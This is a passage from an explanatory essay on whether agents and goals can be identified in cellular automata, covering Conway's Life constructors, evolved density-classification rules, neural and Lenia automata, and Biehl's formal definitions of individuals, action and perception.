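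Real ash is harder because it contains many kinds of object. In the forum thread *Life inside the game of life*, a hobbyist who posts as itaibn reported firing gliders down a single lane into settled ash. With a glider every 200 or 1,000 ticks, the lane tended to get longer, and some runs cleared 10,000 cells. Intervals of 30 and 100 ticks didn't seem to work. Luck played a large part in each run, because the end of the lane could advance or retreat by hundreds of cells.

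With one glider fired every 200 ticks, lengthening the lane by one cell took about 20 gliders, or 4,000 ticks. At that rate, a lane across Flint's whole grid would take about 4 × 10³³ ticks, which is fast enough. The obstacles are objects that absorb gliders. An eater can stop the stream, and so can a beacon, a more common pattern that can absorb any stream with a fixed interval. Widening the lane is also difficult. One method, which alternated between two neighbouring lanes, looked promising until further tests in January 2015 showed that it failed. Another hobbyist, responding to Flint, fired gliders along twenty adjacent lanes and found that the collisions created more ash than they destroyed, and the ash grew back towards the source.

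After new experiments in October 2021, the Life engineer Dave Greene thought a workable cleaning mechanism was much more likely than it had seemed a year earlier, though still unproven. He thought it might be reliable enough to draw the face on more than 99 per cent of backgrounds. The search was still going on in summer 2026. A post in *Construction Challenges and Ideas* describes a reaction found during a search for groups of spaceships (moving patterns) that would clear ash. A single block absorbs two spaceships, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use that pair to remove blocks.

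Clearing doesn't have to be foolproof if the machine can copy itself. A contributor to *Life inside the game of life* pointed out that the number of copies will grow on average as long as fewer than half the attempts fail. Suppose each attempt either succeeds, leaving two machines, or causes an explosion that leaves none. If the chance of success is p, one machine becomes 2p machines on average. A single machine's descendants still die out with probability (1 − p)/p, which is two-thirds when p is 0.6. With twelve independent machines, the chance that all twelve lines die out is less than 1%. In practice, the wreckage from one failure could easily make neighbouring machines more likely to fail.

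The same contributor sketched how such a machine might check its building site. It would set off a small test reaction next to each spot it needed. If the spot was empty, the reaction would send back a glider. If no glider arrived on time, the machine would resume clearing and then test everything again. The contributor doubted this would work, because ash may be too varied for any test reaction and some arrangements would send back a glider even though the spot wasn't empty.

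This design supports the second step of Flint's argument but not the third. It has a sensor of sorts, but it uses the result only to switch between a few fixed routines.

### Constructors and copies

Building in an empty part of the grid is much closer to solved. LifeWiki's *Universal constructor* defines a universal constructor as a pattern that can build anything gliders can build, given the right instructions. Conway proved that Life contains one. In modern designs, a stream of gliders hits a small target called an elbow. Some combinations of gliders push the elbow away or pull it closer, and others make it send out a glider at right angles. The constructor can aim these gliders wherever they are needed by moving the elbow before it fires.

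Such a machine can also remove any object that gliders can remove, but it needs the right instructions for that object. In an unknown patch of ash, it must therefore detect what is there or use a method that works whatever the patch contains.

Self-copying followed in stages. In 2010, Andrew Wade built Gemini, a spaceship that moves by constructing a new copy of its machinery and deleting the old one. Greene built the first self-replicating pattern in 2013, although it reproduces only along a line. LifeWiki's *Unit cell* describes a more flexible design, the 0E0P metacell. Earlier metacells have to fill the whole grid, but a 0E0P metacell takes itself apart when it turns off, and its neighbours rebuild it when it should turn on. It can therefore spread into empty space and, with suitable programming, reproduce in two dimensions. The main advance was in technique rather than components, since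 Michael Simkin has built a self-copying machine that uses the same construction method with parts available in the 1970s, according to cp4space's *self replicator caught on video* (2019).

The most extreme constructor starts as 15 gliders. biggieblog's *Building arbitrary Life patterns in 15 gliders* explains that the distances between the gliders encode the instructions, so 15 are enough to specify an unlimited variety of objects. The gliders first collide to form several moving engines. One engine approaches the building site at a twelfth of the speed of light while signals bounce between the engine and the site. If the engine is D cells away, a signal glider takes 3D ticks to reach it and another 3D to return. By then, the engine has covered half the distance to the site.

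Each round trip therefore halves the distance, and the machine detects whether there is a remainder. In suitable units, a starting distance of 13 becomes 6, then 3, then 1. The remainders are the binary digits of 13, last digit first, and they control the construction.

LifeWiki's *Reverse caber-tosser* records a complete 15-glider design in November 2022 and a 2023 version that builds a spacefiller. A spacefiller is a pattern that spreads a regular texture outwards without limit. In August 2024, Vladan Majerech reduced the instructions for this version to 862,565 bits. So the positions of 15 gliders, with 75 on cells in total, can determine the future of an otherwise empty infinite grid.

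The design's engines leave long trails of debris, and its constructor builds spaceships that travel along these trails and delete them. A finite set of instructions therefore removes an unlimited amount of debris. This is the kind of fixed method described in the objection to Flint, but the trails are regular and the designers knew exactly what they would contain.

These constructors don't answer the control question. Encoding an 862,565-bit instruction as a distance requires about 2^862,565 cells, but a distance within Flint's corner can encode only about 66 bits. A larger machine could store its instructions in cells instead, and the corner has plenty of room for one. But these constructors need clear ground, and the corner's surroundings are full of ash. Another contributor to *Life inside the game of life* noted that living things exploit the variety in their surroundings instead of clearing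 it away first.

### Influence as a definition of agency

Flint proposes that we might define AI as a pattern that starts small but whose starting state has a large effect on the eventual shape of a much bigger region. This definition is useful in a cellular automaton, where nothing marks off an agent's inputs and outputs, because we can compare the final grids without deciding which collisions were observations and which were actions.

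However, influence on its own is too easy to achieve. Suppose we add two colours, red and blue, to Life. Coloured cells never change, and any other cell next to a coloured one takes its colour, with red winning ties. A single red cell in the corner will spread until all 10⁶⁰ cells in the grid are red, whatever the on and off cells were doing, and a single blue cell would turn them all blue.

Flint's requirement that the pattern be able to produce any simple shape rules this out. But an outsider still chooses the smiley face in the control question. We could avoid that by counting how many pictures we can produce by making small changes to the pattern. For a pattern p, let k be the number of pictures that we can obtain on at least 99 per cent of backgrounds by changing at most r cells of p. The range of p is then log₂ k bits. The coloured cell has a range of 1 bit if we may change only that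 cell. In Flint's corner, changing at most one cell gives a range of at most about 133 bits, because there are only 10⁴⁰ cells to choose from.

The random backgrounds are essential because even the five-cell R-pentomino could have a sizeable range on an empty grid, where a small change can rearrange the debris. On a random background, the result would also depend on the surrounding cells, so such changes wouldn't reliably select any outcome. The constructors also lose most of their range there, at least until someone learns to clear ash. As far as anyone has shown, Flint's grid ends up as ash whatever the corner contains, which counts as one picture and gives a range of zero.

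We would still have to decide which final states count as the same picture. A more serious problem is that range need not track agency. A constructor that could clear ash and then draw whatever was on its instruction tape would have an enormous range, but it would be more like a printer than an agent. If we added a mechanism that repaired any small change to the tape, so that the machine always drew a smiley face, its range would fall to zero even though it had become better at producing the face. Range therefore measures how much someone else could steer the grid by adjusting the pattern, and a pattern that resists adjustment may be more agent-like than one that doesn't.

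We can find out what the repaired machine is aiming at by looking at the picture it produces on nearly every background, without being told in advance that it will be a face. But the machine produces a face because an engineer put one on the tape.

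## Automata selected or trained to do a task

One way to give a grid a goal from outside is to write instructions on a tape. Another is outer selection, in which a search by evolution or training tries many local rules or starting patterns, scores each on a task, and keeps those that score well. Because somebody defined the score, we know what the task was. We can therefore study how a rule that refers only to neighbouring cells can carry out a task defined on the whole grid, and whether someone who had only the rule could work out the task.

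### Finding the majority

In the density classification task, every cell in a ring must end up on if most cells started on, and off if most started off. An ordinary computer would count the cells, but each cell in a cellular automaton can store only one bit and has access to only a few neighbours.

Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das, in *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata*, use a ring of 149 cells, an odd number so that there are no ties. A cell's next state depends on its own state and those of the three cells on each side. The ring has 298 ticks to become uniform, and a nearly uniform result scores zero.

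A perfect rule would therefore have two targets, all on and all off, each with exactly half of the starting states in its basin. The task is hard because a state with 75 on cells and one with 74 may differ in a single cell, yet they need opposite results. Near-ties are common if coin tosses set the cells, since about two-thirds of rings then have between 69 and 80 on cells.

The obvious rule is a local vote, in which each cell takes the majority state among seven cells: itself and the three nearest on each side. Crutchfield and colleagues tried it on 10,000 random rings, and it failed on all of them. Four adjacent on cells stay on for ever, because each has all four among its seven, which is a majority. Four adjacent off cells stay off for the same reason. More than 99 per cent of random rings of 149 cells start with both kinds of run, so the vote can never make them uniform.

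A rule that Peter Gács, Georgy Kurdyumov and Leonid Levin designed by hand does much better, classifying about 80 per cent of random rings correctly. According to ProSocial World's *The Evolution of Emergent Computation* (2018), each cell takes the majority state of itself and two neighbours, the first and third to its left if it is off, or the first and third to its right if it is on.

To see how it works, take a border with on cells to the left and off cells to the right:

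```
Tick 0    # # # # # # . . . . . .
Tick 1    # # # # # . # . . . . .
Tick 2    # # # # . # . # . . . .
Tick 3    # # # . # . # . # . . .
```

At a border with on cells to the left and off cells to the right, a checkerboard grows by one cell per tick in each direction. At the opposite border nothing changes, because each cell's next state depends only on cells in the same state as itself.

Suppose a ring has one block of 85 on cells and one of 64 off cells. The checkerboard starts at one border and spreads into both blocks at the same rate, so it replaces the smaller block first, after about 64 ticks. It then has on cells at both ends. It keeps advancing by one cell per tick at one end, but on cells replace it at three cells per tick at the other. After about 64 more ticks, the whole ring is on. The rule has compared the sizes of two blocks, each far larger than a cell's neighbourhood,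 without counting the cells in either.

### Rules found by evolution

Crutchfield and Mitchell's *Evolution of Emergent Computation* (1995) showed that a simple evolutionary process could find methods of this kind without a designer. A seven-cell rule has 128 table entries, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible rules, too many to test one by one.

Crutchfield and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, a search modelled on natural selection. Each run began with 100 random rules and lasted 100 generations. In each generation, the algorithm scored every rule on 100 fresh starting rings, kept the best 20 rules and replaced the other 80 with offspring. It made each offspring by joining part of one good rule's table to part of another's, then flipping each entry with a probability of 1.6 per cent.

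Of 300 runs, 11 produced rules that turn almost every ring all on, or almost every ring all off, which gives the right answer half the time. Another 280 produced "block-expanding" rules. One of these turns the ring all on unless the ring contains a block of about eight adjacent off cells, which the rule expands to fill the ring. Only nine runs produced rules that compare regions, as the hand-made rule does.

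Later searches did better. David Andre and colleagues used genetic programming, which breeds small programs that generate the rule table, and about 2,500 times as much computation. Hugues Juillé and Jordan Pollack used coevolution, in which the search also adapts the starting rings to favour densities that best distinguish good rules from bad ones. Crutchfield and colleagues report these success rates on random rings, in per cent:

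| Rule | 149 cells | 599 cells | 999 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local majority vote | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Block-expanding rule | 65.6 | 52.3 | 50.4 |
| Best region-comparing rule from the 300 runs | 77.5 | 74.0 | 72.8 |
| Genetic programming | 82.8 | 76.5 | 72.3 |
| Coevolution | 86.3 | 82.2 | 80.4 |

As the ring gets larger, the hand-made rule's success rate falls more slowly than the coevolved rule's. Wolz and de Oliveira later reported a few thousand rules better than the best one then known, in *Very Effective Evolutionary Techniques for Searching Cellular Automata Rule Spaces*.

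The block-expanding rules show that a rule's score isn't enough to tell what the rule does. They scored about 90 per cent during the search, which used rings of all densities, many with a clear majority. A long block of off cells is a useful clue on a ring of 149 cells, because it's more likely when most cells are off. But chance alone produces a block of eight off cells in about a quarter of random rings of 149 cells, and in about 86 per cent of those with 999. On the larger rings the clue is nearly useless, and the rules do no better than guessing. In 280 of the 300 runs of the search, selection for finding the majority produced a rule that finds long blocks instead.

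Crutchfield and colleagues also traced the ancestors of the best region-comparing rule. Checkerboards had already appeared in generation 8, but altering the table entries that let them spread didn't change the success rate. By generation 17, suppressing them reduced the success rate from 59.5 to 54 per cent. Biologists call such a trait, which first appears without a use and acquires one later, an exaptation.

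In generation 17, the border between on cells on the left and off cells on the right still drifted right by one cell every three ticks, which gave on regions an unfair advantage. In generation 18 the border stopped moving, which raised the success rate to 69.1 per cent.

### Boundaries that carry information

Crutchfield and colleagues call each region with a regular pattern a domain, and each boundary between domains a particle. They identify the domains with computational mechanics, the theory behind causal states. The best rule from their 300 runs works much like the hand-made one with left and right exchanged. It has three domains (on, off and checkerboard) and five lasting particles:

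| Left of boundary | Right of boundary | Movement per tick |
|---|---|---|
| On | Off | None |
| Off | Checkerboard | 1 cell left |
| Checkerboard | On | 1 cell right |
| Checkerboard | Off | 3 cells left |
| On | Checkerboard | 3 cells right |

A boundary with off cells to the left and on cells to the right lasts only one tick, then splits into the two slow particles, with a growing checkerboard between them.

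Each particle carries information about cells that may now be far away. The last particle in the table, for example, appears when a slow particle crosses an off region and hits the stationary boundary at its far end. If the other slow particle is still crossing the neighbouring on region at that point, the off region was the smaller of the two. The new fast particle then catches the remaining slow one, and both disappear, leaving only on cells.

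Collisions can also combine information from several regions. Suppose an island of 9 off cells lies next to an island of 12 on cells, with a large on region to their left and a large off region to their right. A checkerboard starts between the islands and uses up the off island at tick 9, which sends a fast particle to the right. At tick 12 it uses up the on island, which sends a fast particle to the left. The two particles meet at tick 14 and leave a stationary boundary. Of the 21 cells the islands occupied, the 15 to the left of the boundary are now on and the 6 to its right are off, so the local majority has grown from 12 to 9 to 15 to 6. Both groups of cells have joined the large regions beside them, and the position of the new boundary affects later collisions over longer distances.

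Most of the rule's failures come from two kinds of error. In the first kind, the rule produces regions in the first few ticks, before clear domains have formed, whose total sizes don't reflect the original majority. The particles then compare these regions correctly but give the wrong answer. In the second kind, the totals are right but the arrangement of the regions leads to the wrong result. One ring had 65 on cells and 61 off cells in its regions at tick 8 but still ended all off, because some of the on regions lay inside off regions and were too small to survive on their own. This kind of error becomes more common as the ring gets larger.

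The particles also explain why another evolved rule does worse. This rule uses stripes instead of a checkerboard, and the stripes close in on the far end of an on region twice as fast as on the far end of an off region. Given a block of 85 on cells and a block of 64 off cells, it therefore cuts off the larger block first and wrongly turns the whole ring off. This error would have been hard to predict from the 128 entries in the rule's table.

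### Predicting the automaton from its particles

If the particles carry out the computation, a model that contains only particles should succeed about as often as the automaton. Hordijk, Crutchfield and Mitchell (1998), in *Mechanisms of Emergent Computation in Cellular Automata*, tested this on ten evolved rules. Five were successive stages in the evolution of a rule for density classification. The other five came from a synchronisation task, in which all the cells must end up switching on and off together.

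The model leaves out what happens before the domains form. It places particles at random on a line, using frequencies measured in the real automaton, and moves each one at its known speed. When two meet, it looks up the result in a catalogue. For simplicity, Hordijk and colleagues assume that particles have no width and that collisions are instantaneous and never involve more than two particles. Some pairs can produce more than one result, depending on how they meet, and the model picks one at random using the observed probabilities.

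These are the success rates on 149 cells, in per cent:

| Stage | Majority: automaton | Majority: model | Synchronisation: automaton | Synchronisation: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 51.5 | 52.9 | 31.6 | 33.2 |
| 3 | 54.9 | 54.1 | 50.6 | 49.2 |
| 4 | 69.2 | 74.5 | 99.9 | 96.6 |
| 5 | 77.0 | 76.9 | 100.0 | 96.0 |

The largest gap, in stage 4 of the majority task, is about five percentage points. Crutchfield and colleagues trace it to an extra, slowly disappearing domain that the model leaves out. Part of the gap in the last two synchronisation rules comes from a zigzag domain that repeats every four cells. This domain can't fill a real ring of 149 cells, because 149 isn't divisible by four, but it can fill the model's ring, where it counts as a failure.

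The test compares overall success rates, not results on individual rings, so errors in opposite directions could cancel out. The model is also helped by taking its starting frequencies from the automaton, after an average of 10 to 40 ticks. But from then on it contains no cells, and it still reproduces most of the differences between good and bad rules. This is strong evidence that a local rule can carry out a task on the whole ring through a higher level with approximate laws of its own.

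### Why no rule is perfect

In 1995, Mark Land and Richard Belew proved that no two-state rule with a finite neighbourhood can classify density perfectly on rings of every size. *Density classification on infinite lattices and trees* (2011) gives a short new proof that also covers rules involving chance. For deterministic rules, the main step is showing that a perfect rule could never change the number of on cells.

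Suppose a perfect rule turned a five-cell ring with two cells on into one with three on. We could then make a larger ring from 100 copies of the original five cells and a block of 99 extra on cells. This ring has 299 on cells and 300 off cells, so the rule must eventually turn it all off. After one tick, almost every copy has gained an on cell, and the extra block is still on except perhaps near its ends. The ring now has about 399 on cells out of 599, so the same rule must eventually turn it all on, which is a contradiction. A similar construction works if a rule reduces the number of on cells. A perfect rule would therefore have to keep the number constant, but then it could never make a mixed ring uniform.

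The proof still allows rules that come very close. *Two-dimensional traffic rules and the density classification problem* (2016) notes that a family of one-dimensional probabilistic rules can make the probability of error as small as we like, though never zero.

Fukś showed in *Solution of the Density Classification Problem with Two Cellular Automata Rules* that using two rules in turn also gives perfect answers. The first is rule 184, a traffic model that treats on cells as cars and never changes their number. If fewer than half the cells are on, it spreads the on cells out until no two are adjacent. If more than half are on, it does the same to the off cells. Rule 232, a majority vote among three cells, can then turn every cell to the majority state, because the minority state no longer has any runs of adjacent cells for the vote to preserve. But something outside the ring has to count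 the time steps and switch every cell to the second rule.

### Growing and repairing a shape

Density classification has only two possible answers, but a neural cellular automaton can be trained to produce a whole picture. Each cell's state is a list of numbers instead of a single bit, and every cell uses the same small neural network as its local rule. Because the network's outputs change smoothly with its parameters, we can train it by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

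The best-known example is *Growing Neural Cellular Automata* (2020), by Alexander Mordvintsev and colleagues, which trains a rule to grow a single living cell into a particular picture, such as a lizard. According to *Self-Replicating Neural Cellular Automata*, each cell has 16 numbers, a network with about 8,000 parameters updates them, and a random selection of cells updates at each tick. The trained rule can grow the picture, stop growing and regenerate missing parts.

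These abilities depended on what the training rewarded. When Mordvintsev and colleagues scored only the picture after a limited number of ticks, many rules reached it and then decayed or kept growing. To make the picture last, they used the results of earlier runs as new starting states and required the rule to return to the same picture. They made repair more reliable by cutting pieces out of some of these starting states. In terms of optimising systems, the training gradually enlarged the target's basin of attraction. A trained rule can restore missing parts of its picture although no cell has a copy of the whole, but it acquired this ability because training compared its results with the designer's picture.

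In a 2023 study, *The scaling of goals from cellular to anatomical homeostasis*, Léo Pio-Lopez and colleagues also gave each cell a goal of its own, which was to keep its internal energy near a set level, a form of homeostasis. They then used an evolutionary search to find rules under which a whole tissue would form three coloured bands, a standard problem in developmental biology known as the French flag problem.

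The search succeeded. The tissues also recovered from disturbances and remained stable for a long time, although the search hadn't directly selected for either. Some suddenly reorganised long after settling. Pio-Lopez and colleagues see the results as cell-level homeostasis scaling up to a goal of the tissue. That describes the mechanism fairly, but the designers supplied both the energy level and the flag, so the study doesn't show that a tissue-level goal would appear if the score didn't include one.

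### Moving patterns in Lenia

Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search*, looked for patterns that could move into new surroundings and survive collisions. They used Lenia, a continuous relative of Life in which each cell holds a number between 0 and 1. At every tick, weighted averages of the surrounding cells' values determine how much each cell's value grows or decays.

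The version in the study has 132 adjustable parameters and an adjustable starting patch of 40 by 40 cells. The obstacles are discs in a separate layer of the grid, and a fixed rule destroys any part of a pattern that enters them. Since the pattern has no other access to that layer, it can detect an obstacle only by being deformed. Moving patterns that people had earlier found by hand in Lenia often died on contact with an obstacle.

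A small change in the parameters can make a pattern vanish or fill the grid, so gradient descent from a random start rarely gets far. Hamon and colleagues combined it with a diversity search, which looks for many different results instead of one best result, and a curriculum, which makes the task harder in stages. Each run began with 40 random settings and recorded where each pattern's centre of mass ended up after 50 ticks. It then repeated these steps 120 times:

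1. Choose a new target position, usually a little beyond those already reached.
2. Take the earlier setting whose pattern ended nearest to that position.
3. Adjust the setting by gradient descent to reduce the difference between the final grid and a disc of matter at the target. In four steps out of five, make a random mutation first and use fewer rounds of adjustment.
4. Test the result among 20 arrangements of obstacles, and record where it ends up.

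The left half of the grid had no obstacles, and the right half had eight, in new random positions for each simulation. The search therefore first found patterns that hold together, then patterns that move, and then faster ones that still reach the target after being damaged.

To count as a "sensorimotor agent", a pattern had to remain in one piece, keep moving, and survive at least 95 per cent of its obstacle tests. Each test lasted 2,000 ticks, forty times as long as a training simulation, and had 24 obstacles, including one placed directly in the pattern's path. Ten runs of the search gave these results, compared with a random search that used the same number of simulations:

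| | Guided search | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations | about 117,000 | 117,000 |
| Settings tested as results | 1,600 | 117,000 |
| Stable moving patterns | 486 | 30 |
| Of these, survived at least 95% of obstacle tests | 261 | 20 |

Nine of the ten guided runs found at least one sensorimotor agent. The guided search clearly found more of these agents than the random search, and its agents moved faster among obstacles. But moving patterns from the random search were no less likely to pass the obstacle test (20 out of 30 passed, compared with 261 out of 486 from the guided search). This may be partly because the guided total includes patterns from early in the curriculum, when the targets still lay outside the obstacle area. Hamon and colleagues found that robustness increased as the targets moved further away.

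They then tested the ten best patterns in conditions the search had not used. The patterns almost always survived among 48 obstacles and coped with obstacles of different sizes and moderate speeds, though fast ones often killed them. Every pattern survived when only a random selection of cells updated at each tick, and the patterns also tolerated moderate noise. Most still worked when enlarged or shrunk, but some died at 15 per cent of their original size. Patterns also often died when grown from some simpler starting patches, such as a small or perfectly symmetrical disc.

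Other tests were more informal. When Hamon and colleagues erased part of one pattern, the rest rebuilt it and set off in a new direction, which suggests that the repair process determines the direction of travel. Several copies of a pattern in one grid could often collide without merging, although the search had used only one at a time. In some cases two patterns stayed close together, separated to pass an obstacle, and then rejoined. In others, a collision produced a third pattern that behaved like the first two.

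This is much better evidence of robustness than we have for Life's glider, and the patterns did not need a separate sensor or controller. It is less clear that "agent" is the right word. In the preprint of the same title, Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2024) called any pattern that stayed in one piece an agent, and acknowledged that several of their analyses were "empirical estimations or subjective". The journal version reports the same counts but uses more careful terms. It calls these patterns "stable solitons", and counts only those that also move and pass the obstacle test as sensorimotor agents. It still describes the tests as specific to this system.

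The patterns' behaviour also differs from what the search rewarded. The search scored patterns on having a disc of matter at a certain place after 50 ticks, but they don't stop there and are still moving after 2,000 ticks. An observer might reasonably say that they tend to stay intact and keep going, but could not work out the target's coordinates.

### Automata that compete for territory

In *Evolving Many Worlds*, Berdica, Foerster and colleagues (2026) removed the fixed target from the outer search. Each world is a grid shared by several neural automata, usually three or seven. Every automaton proposes a change to each cell it occupies, along with numbers that represent attack and defence. The cell's next state blends the proposals, weighted by how well each automaton's attack matches up against the others' defences. An automaton disappears from any cell where its share falls to 40 per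 cent or less, so no more than two can occupy the same cell.

The automata also learn while the world is running. Every few ticks, each one adjusts its own parameters by gradient descent to increase its total territory. Both the goal of expanding and the way of pursuing it are therefore part of the design. The adjustment uses the automaton's territory across the whole grid, so it isn't a local rule.

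An outer search works on 30 such worlds at once. A world scores higher when its patterns of occupation differ from those of earlier worlds and when its pictures, compared using an image-recognition model, differ from those of the other current worlds. Every fifth round, the search replaces the lowest-scoring quarter with altered copies of worlds from the top quarter. The copies keep the trained networks and the current grid, so learning continues from where the parent left off.

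Over 500 rounds, the search produced spiral waves, groups of cells that sent out small clusters to colonise distant areas, and large shapes that changed form as they moved. The grid tended towards noise with the original fixed settings, while a random search over settings found some regular cycles. In worlds with seven automata, several coexisted in essentially every frame. The average entropy of the mixture was about 2.3 bits, or 82 per cent of the maximum.

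These measurements show that the worlds stayed varied, but not that the large shapes were pursuing anything. Berdica and colleagues identified the shapes by eye and gave some names such as "amoeba" and "alien". Unlike Hamon and colleagues, they didn't test whether a shape would recover from damage. They also note that the image model may favour the kinds of difference that a system trained on natural images would detect. Each automaton has the goal of gaining territory, and the outer search rewards novelty, but we can't infer from either goal whether a colony that sends out clusters has a purpose, or what that purpose would be.

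### Working back from the rule to the task

In each of these experiments, the designers knew how performance would be scored before they looked at the behaviour. Inferring the task from the behaviour would be much harder. The particles can be found without knowing the task, since they are boundaries between patterns that the rule preserves, but particles alone don't imply a task. Elementary rule 18, which nobody selected for any task, also has a regular domain and a particle. Crutchfield and colleagues explain that its particles wander at random and annihilate in pairs when they meet.

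A mechanism that does something useful may have been designed or selected for a different purpose. Gács, Kurdyumov and Levin designed their rule to work reliably despite random errors, not to classify density. Selection for finding the majority later produced a rule that works in nearly the same way. From the two rule tables alone, we couldn't tell that one was designed to resist errors and the other was selected to find majorities.

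ProSocial World describes a similar case in plants. Researchers found that the pores on a leaf open and close in patches whose movements closely resemble those of density-classifying automata. The resemblance may well explain how the pores coordinate, but it doesn't show that the leaf is finding a majority. The usual view is that the pores balance carbon dioxide intake against water loss.

An observer could still make a good guess about the evolved rule by comparing many starting rings with their final states. The description "it finds the majority" would be correct for 77.5 per cent of random rings. "It lets the larger regions win, once regions have formed" would probably predict better, because it would also cover the many cases in which the first few ticks give the wrong side the advantage. The best predictive description would then differ from the criterion used to select the rule.

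The guess also relies on the final state being easy to recognise as an answer. On any ring with an odd number of cells, Rule 184 produces a final pattern that contains adjacent on cells if on cells were in the majority, and adjacent off cells if they were not. Crutchfield and colleagues point out that the rule classifies density perfectly if we accept this pattern as the answer. The proof that no rule can do so doesn't apply, because it assumes that the answer must be a uniform ring. Reading the result takes almost no computation, so we can't attribute the classification to the observer. But the same rule also models traffic, and nothing in its eight table entries makes finding the majority its goal.

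## Where an individual begins and ends in the grid

Almost every test so far has started with someone choosing a pattern. Krakovna and Kumar's definitions take the pattern as given, and Flint's control question specifies a corner of the grid. To search an unlabelled grid for agents, we first need a way to find individuals, which are patterns extended in space and time that count as single things distinct from their surroundings. Several methods find individuals without specifying a goal, but they also pick out soap bubbles, burning fuses and cells that never change, so finding an individual is at most a first step towards finding an agent.

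### A glider is not a set of cells

The simplest way to mark out an individual is to list its cells. This works for a block, which stays where it is. But a glider's 3 by 3 square moves one cell diagonally every four ticks, so after 12 ticks it shares no cells with its starting position. Animals also replace their molecules, and we still count them as the same animals.

We could let the list change over time. The state of a given cell at a given tick is a random variable, meaning its value can differ between runs, and a set of these variables can follow the glider's path across the grid. Biehl (2018) explains in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* why this still fails. The glider exists only in some runs and may take a different path in others, but the variables along the original path exist in every run, even if nothing ever enters those cells.

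Biehl therefore identifies an individual with a spatiotemporal pattern, which specifies the states of particular cells at particular ticks. Like a glider, such a pattern occurs in some runs and not in others. But most patterns are poor candidates for individuals. For example, half a glider at one tick and half of a distant block ten ticks later together form a spatiotemporal pattern.

### Parts that make each other more probable

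Biehl distinguishes individuals from arbitrary patterns by requiring every part of a pattern to make the other parts more probable. An arm is far more likely to appear with a body attached than on its own, whereas a monkey's leg barely raises the probability of a nearby tree trunk.

Let x be a pattern, and let π be a way of cutting it into parts x<sub>b</sub>. The specific local integration of x under that cut is

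mi<sub>π</sub>(x) = log₂ [ p(x) / ∏ p(x<sub>b</sub>) ],

where the product runs over all the parts. It compares the pattern's actual probability with the probability it would have if its parts were independent. The complete local integration, ι(x), is the lowest score that any cut into two or more parts can produce. Biehl counts x as an individual if ι(x) is above zero.

One of Biehl's examples has two cells and lasts three ticks. A fair coin toss sets each cell at the start, and neither ever changes. The table gives the lowest-scoring cut for three patterns.

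| Pattern | Probability | Cut | Product of the parts | ι |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 on at ticks 0, 1 and 2 | 1/2 | Tick 0 from the rest | 1/2 × 1/2 | 1 bit |
| Both cells on at tick 0 | 1/4 | Cell 1 from cell 2 | 1/2 × 1/2 | 0 bits |
| Both cells on at all three ticks | 1/4 | Cell 1 from cell 2 | 1/2 × 1/2 | 0 bits |

The history of one cell is an individual, and the two cells together are not, which seems right. However, "cell 1 on at ticks 0 and 2" also scores 1 bit, even though it skips tick 1. Each run contains eight overlapping individuals, four for each cell.

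Biehl also proves a theorem that connects these individuals to the run as a whole. Suppose we score every way of cutting up the entire run, and discard any cut that we could subdivide further without raising its score. Every part of the remaining cuts is then either a single cell at a single tick or an individual, and every individual appears in at least one of these cuts. The two-cell example has 203 cuts, including the one that leaves the run whole. Only that cut and the one that separates the history of cell 1 from that of cell 2 score zero. We discard the cut that leaves the run whole, because separating the two histories subdivides it without raising the score.

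In a noisy version, the pair of cells keeps its state with probability 0.97 and switches to each of the other three states with probability 0.01. The first pattern in the table still scores 0.97 bits. But "both cells on at ticks 0 and 1" now scores about 0.014 bits, because the noise changes both cells at once more often than independent noise would. Any score above zero is enough, so the two cells now also form an individual. We could exclude it by raising the threshold, but the definition gives no basis for choosing a higher one.

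The full calculation is infeasible for Life, since even a glider's 3 by 3 square at two successive ticks contains 18 places, which we can cut up in about 682 billion ways. But we can still check single cuts. Suppose coin tosses set the grid at tick 0, and consider a pattern made up of a block and its border of off cells at tick 0, with the block's four cells still on at tick 1. We then cut off one of the block's cells at tick 0. If that cell had been off, the other three would have turned it on by tick 1, so the rest of the pattern gives no information about whether it was on at tick 0. The cut therefore scores exactly zero, which is enough to show that this pattern isn't an individual.

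A block thus fails because it can repair itself. If we turn off any one on cell in a glider or an eater, the next shape is different, so the same kind of cut scores 1 bit (given a wide enough border of off cells). Either might still fail on another cut. The block's result also depends on where the record starts. In a grid that has already settled, three on cells in that arrangement are almost always part of a complete block, and the cut that ruled the block out then counts in its favour.

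Biehl points out that a soap bubble also meets the criterion, since half a bubble lasts only a split second. The measure is meant to identify individuals, and further conditions are needed to determine which of them are agents.

### Actions and perceptions of a pattern

Two of those conditions are that an agent acts and that it perceives. Acting is hard to define in a cellular automaton because the rule determines everything that happens. It is even harder to define for a pattern, which includes its own future and so has no choices to make.

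Biehl and Polani (2017), in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, get round this by comparing runs. An individual acts at tick t if another possible run contains an individual that

- occupies the same cells at tick t,
- has exactly the same surroundings at tick t, and
- differs from the first individual at tick t + 1.

Under this definition, an individual's behaviour cannot be predicted from its surroundings alone. A south-east glider qualifies because a south-west glider could occupy the same square in an equally empty grid and take a different shape at the next step.

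A cell that never changes also counts as acting under this definition. In the two-cell example, cell 1 may be on or off for the same state of cell 2, and that difference is still there one tick later, so cell 1 acts at every tick by staying as it is. Random events can count as actions too. Biehl and Polani accept this because they don't require actions to have a purpose, and they leave the definition of goals to future work.

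Their definition of perception works in the other direction. We take all the individuals that share the same past up to tick t but may continue differently. We then group the possible surroundings at tick t so that all those in a group give the same probabilities for what the individual becomes at tick t + 1. Each group is one perception. For a glider, this means grouping the 16.8 million settings of the cells around it by their effect on its next shape, leaving out those that destroy it. In this sense, an eater perceives a glider as soon as the glider changes the eater's shape, but a car door would also perceive an object that dents it.

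These definitions extend an older model in which the agent is one random process and its surroundings are another. In that model, the definition of perception reduces to the usual one, and an agent can act exactly when its next state is uncertain given the state of its surroundings. But the older model can't represent a glider, because it assumes that the agent is present in every run and always consists of the same variables.

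Perceptions are well defined only if no run contains two individuals that share a past and then diverge. Biehl's integrated patterns violate this condition even in the two-cell example. "Cell 1 on at ticks 0 and 1" and "cell 1 on at ticks 0 and 2" are the same at tick 0, differ at tick 1, and both occur whenever cell 1 is on. We would have to choose which of the overlapping patterns to count, and the perceptions depend on that choice.

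### How well a system predicts its own future

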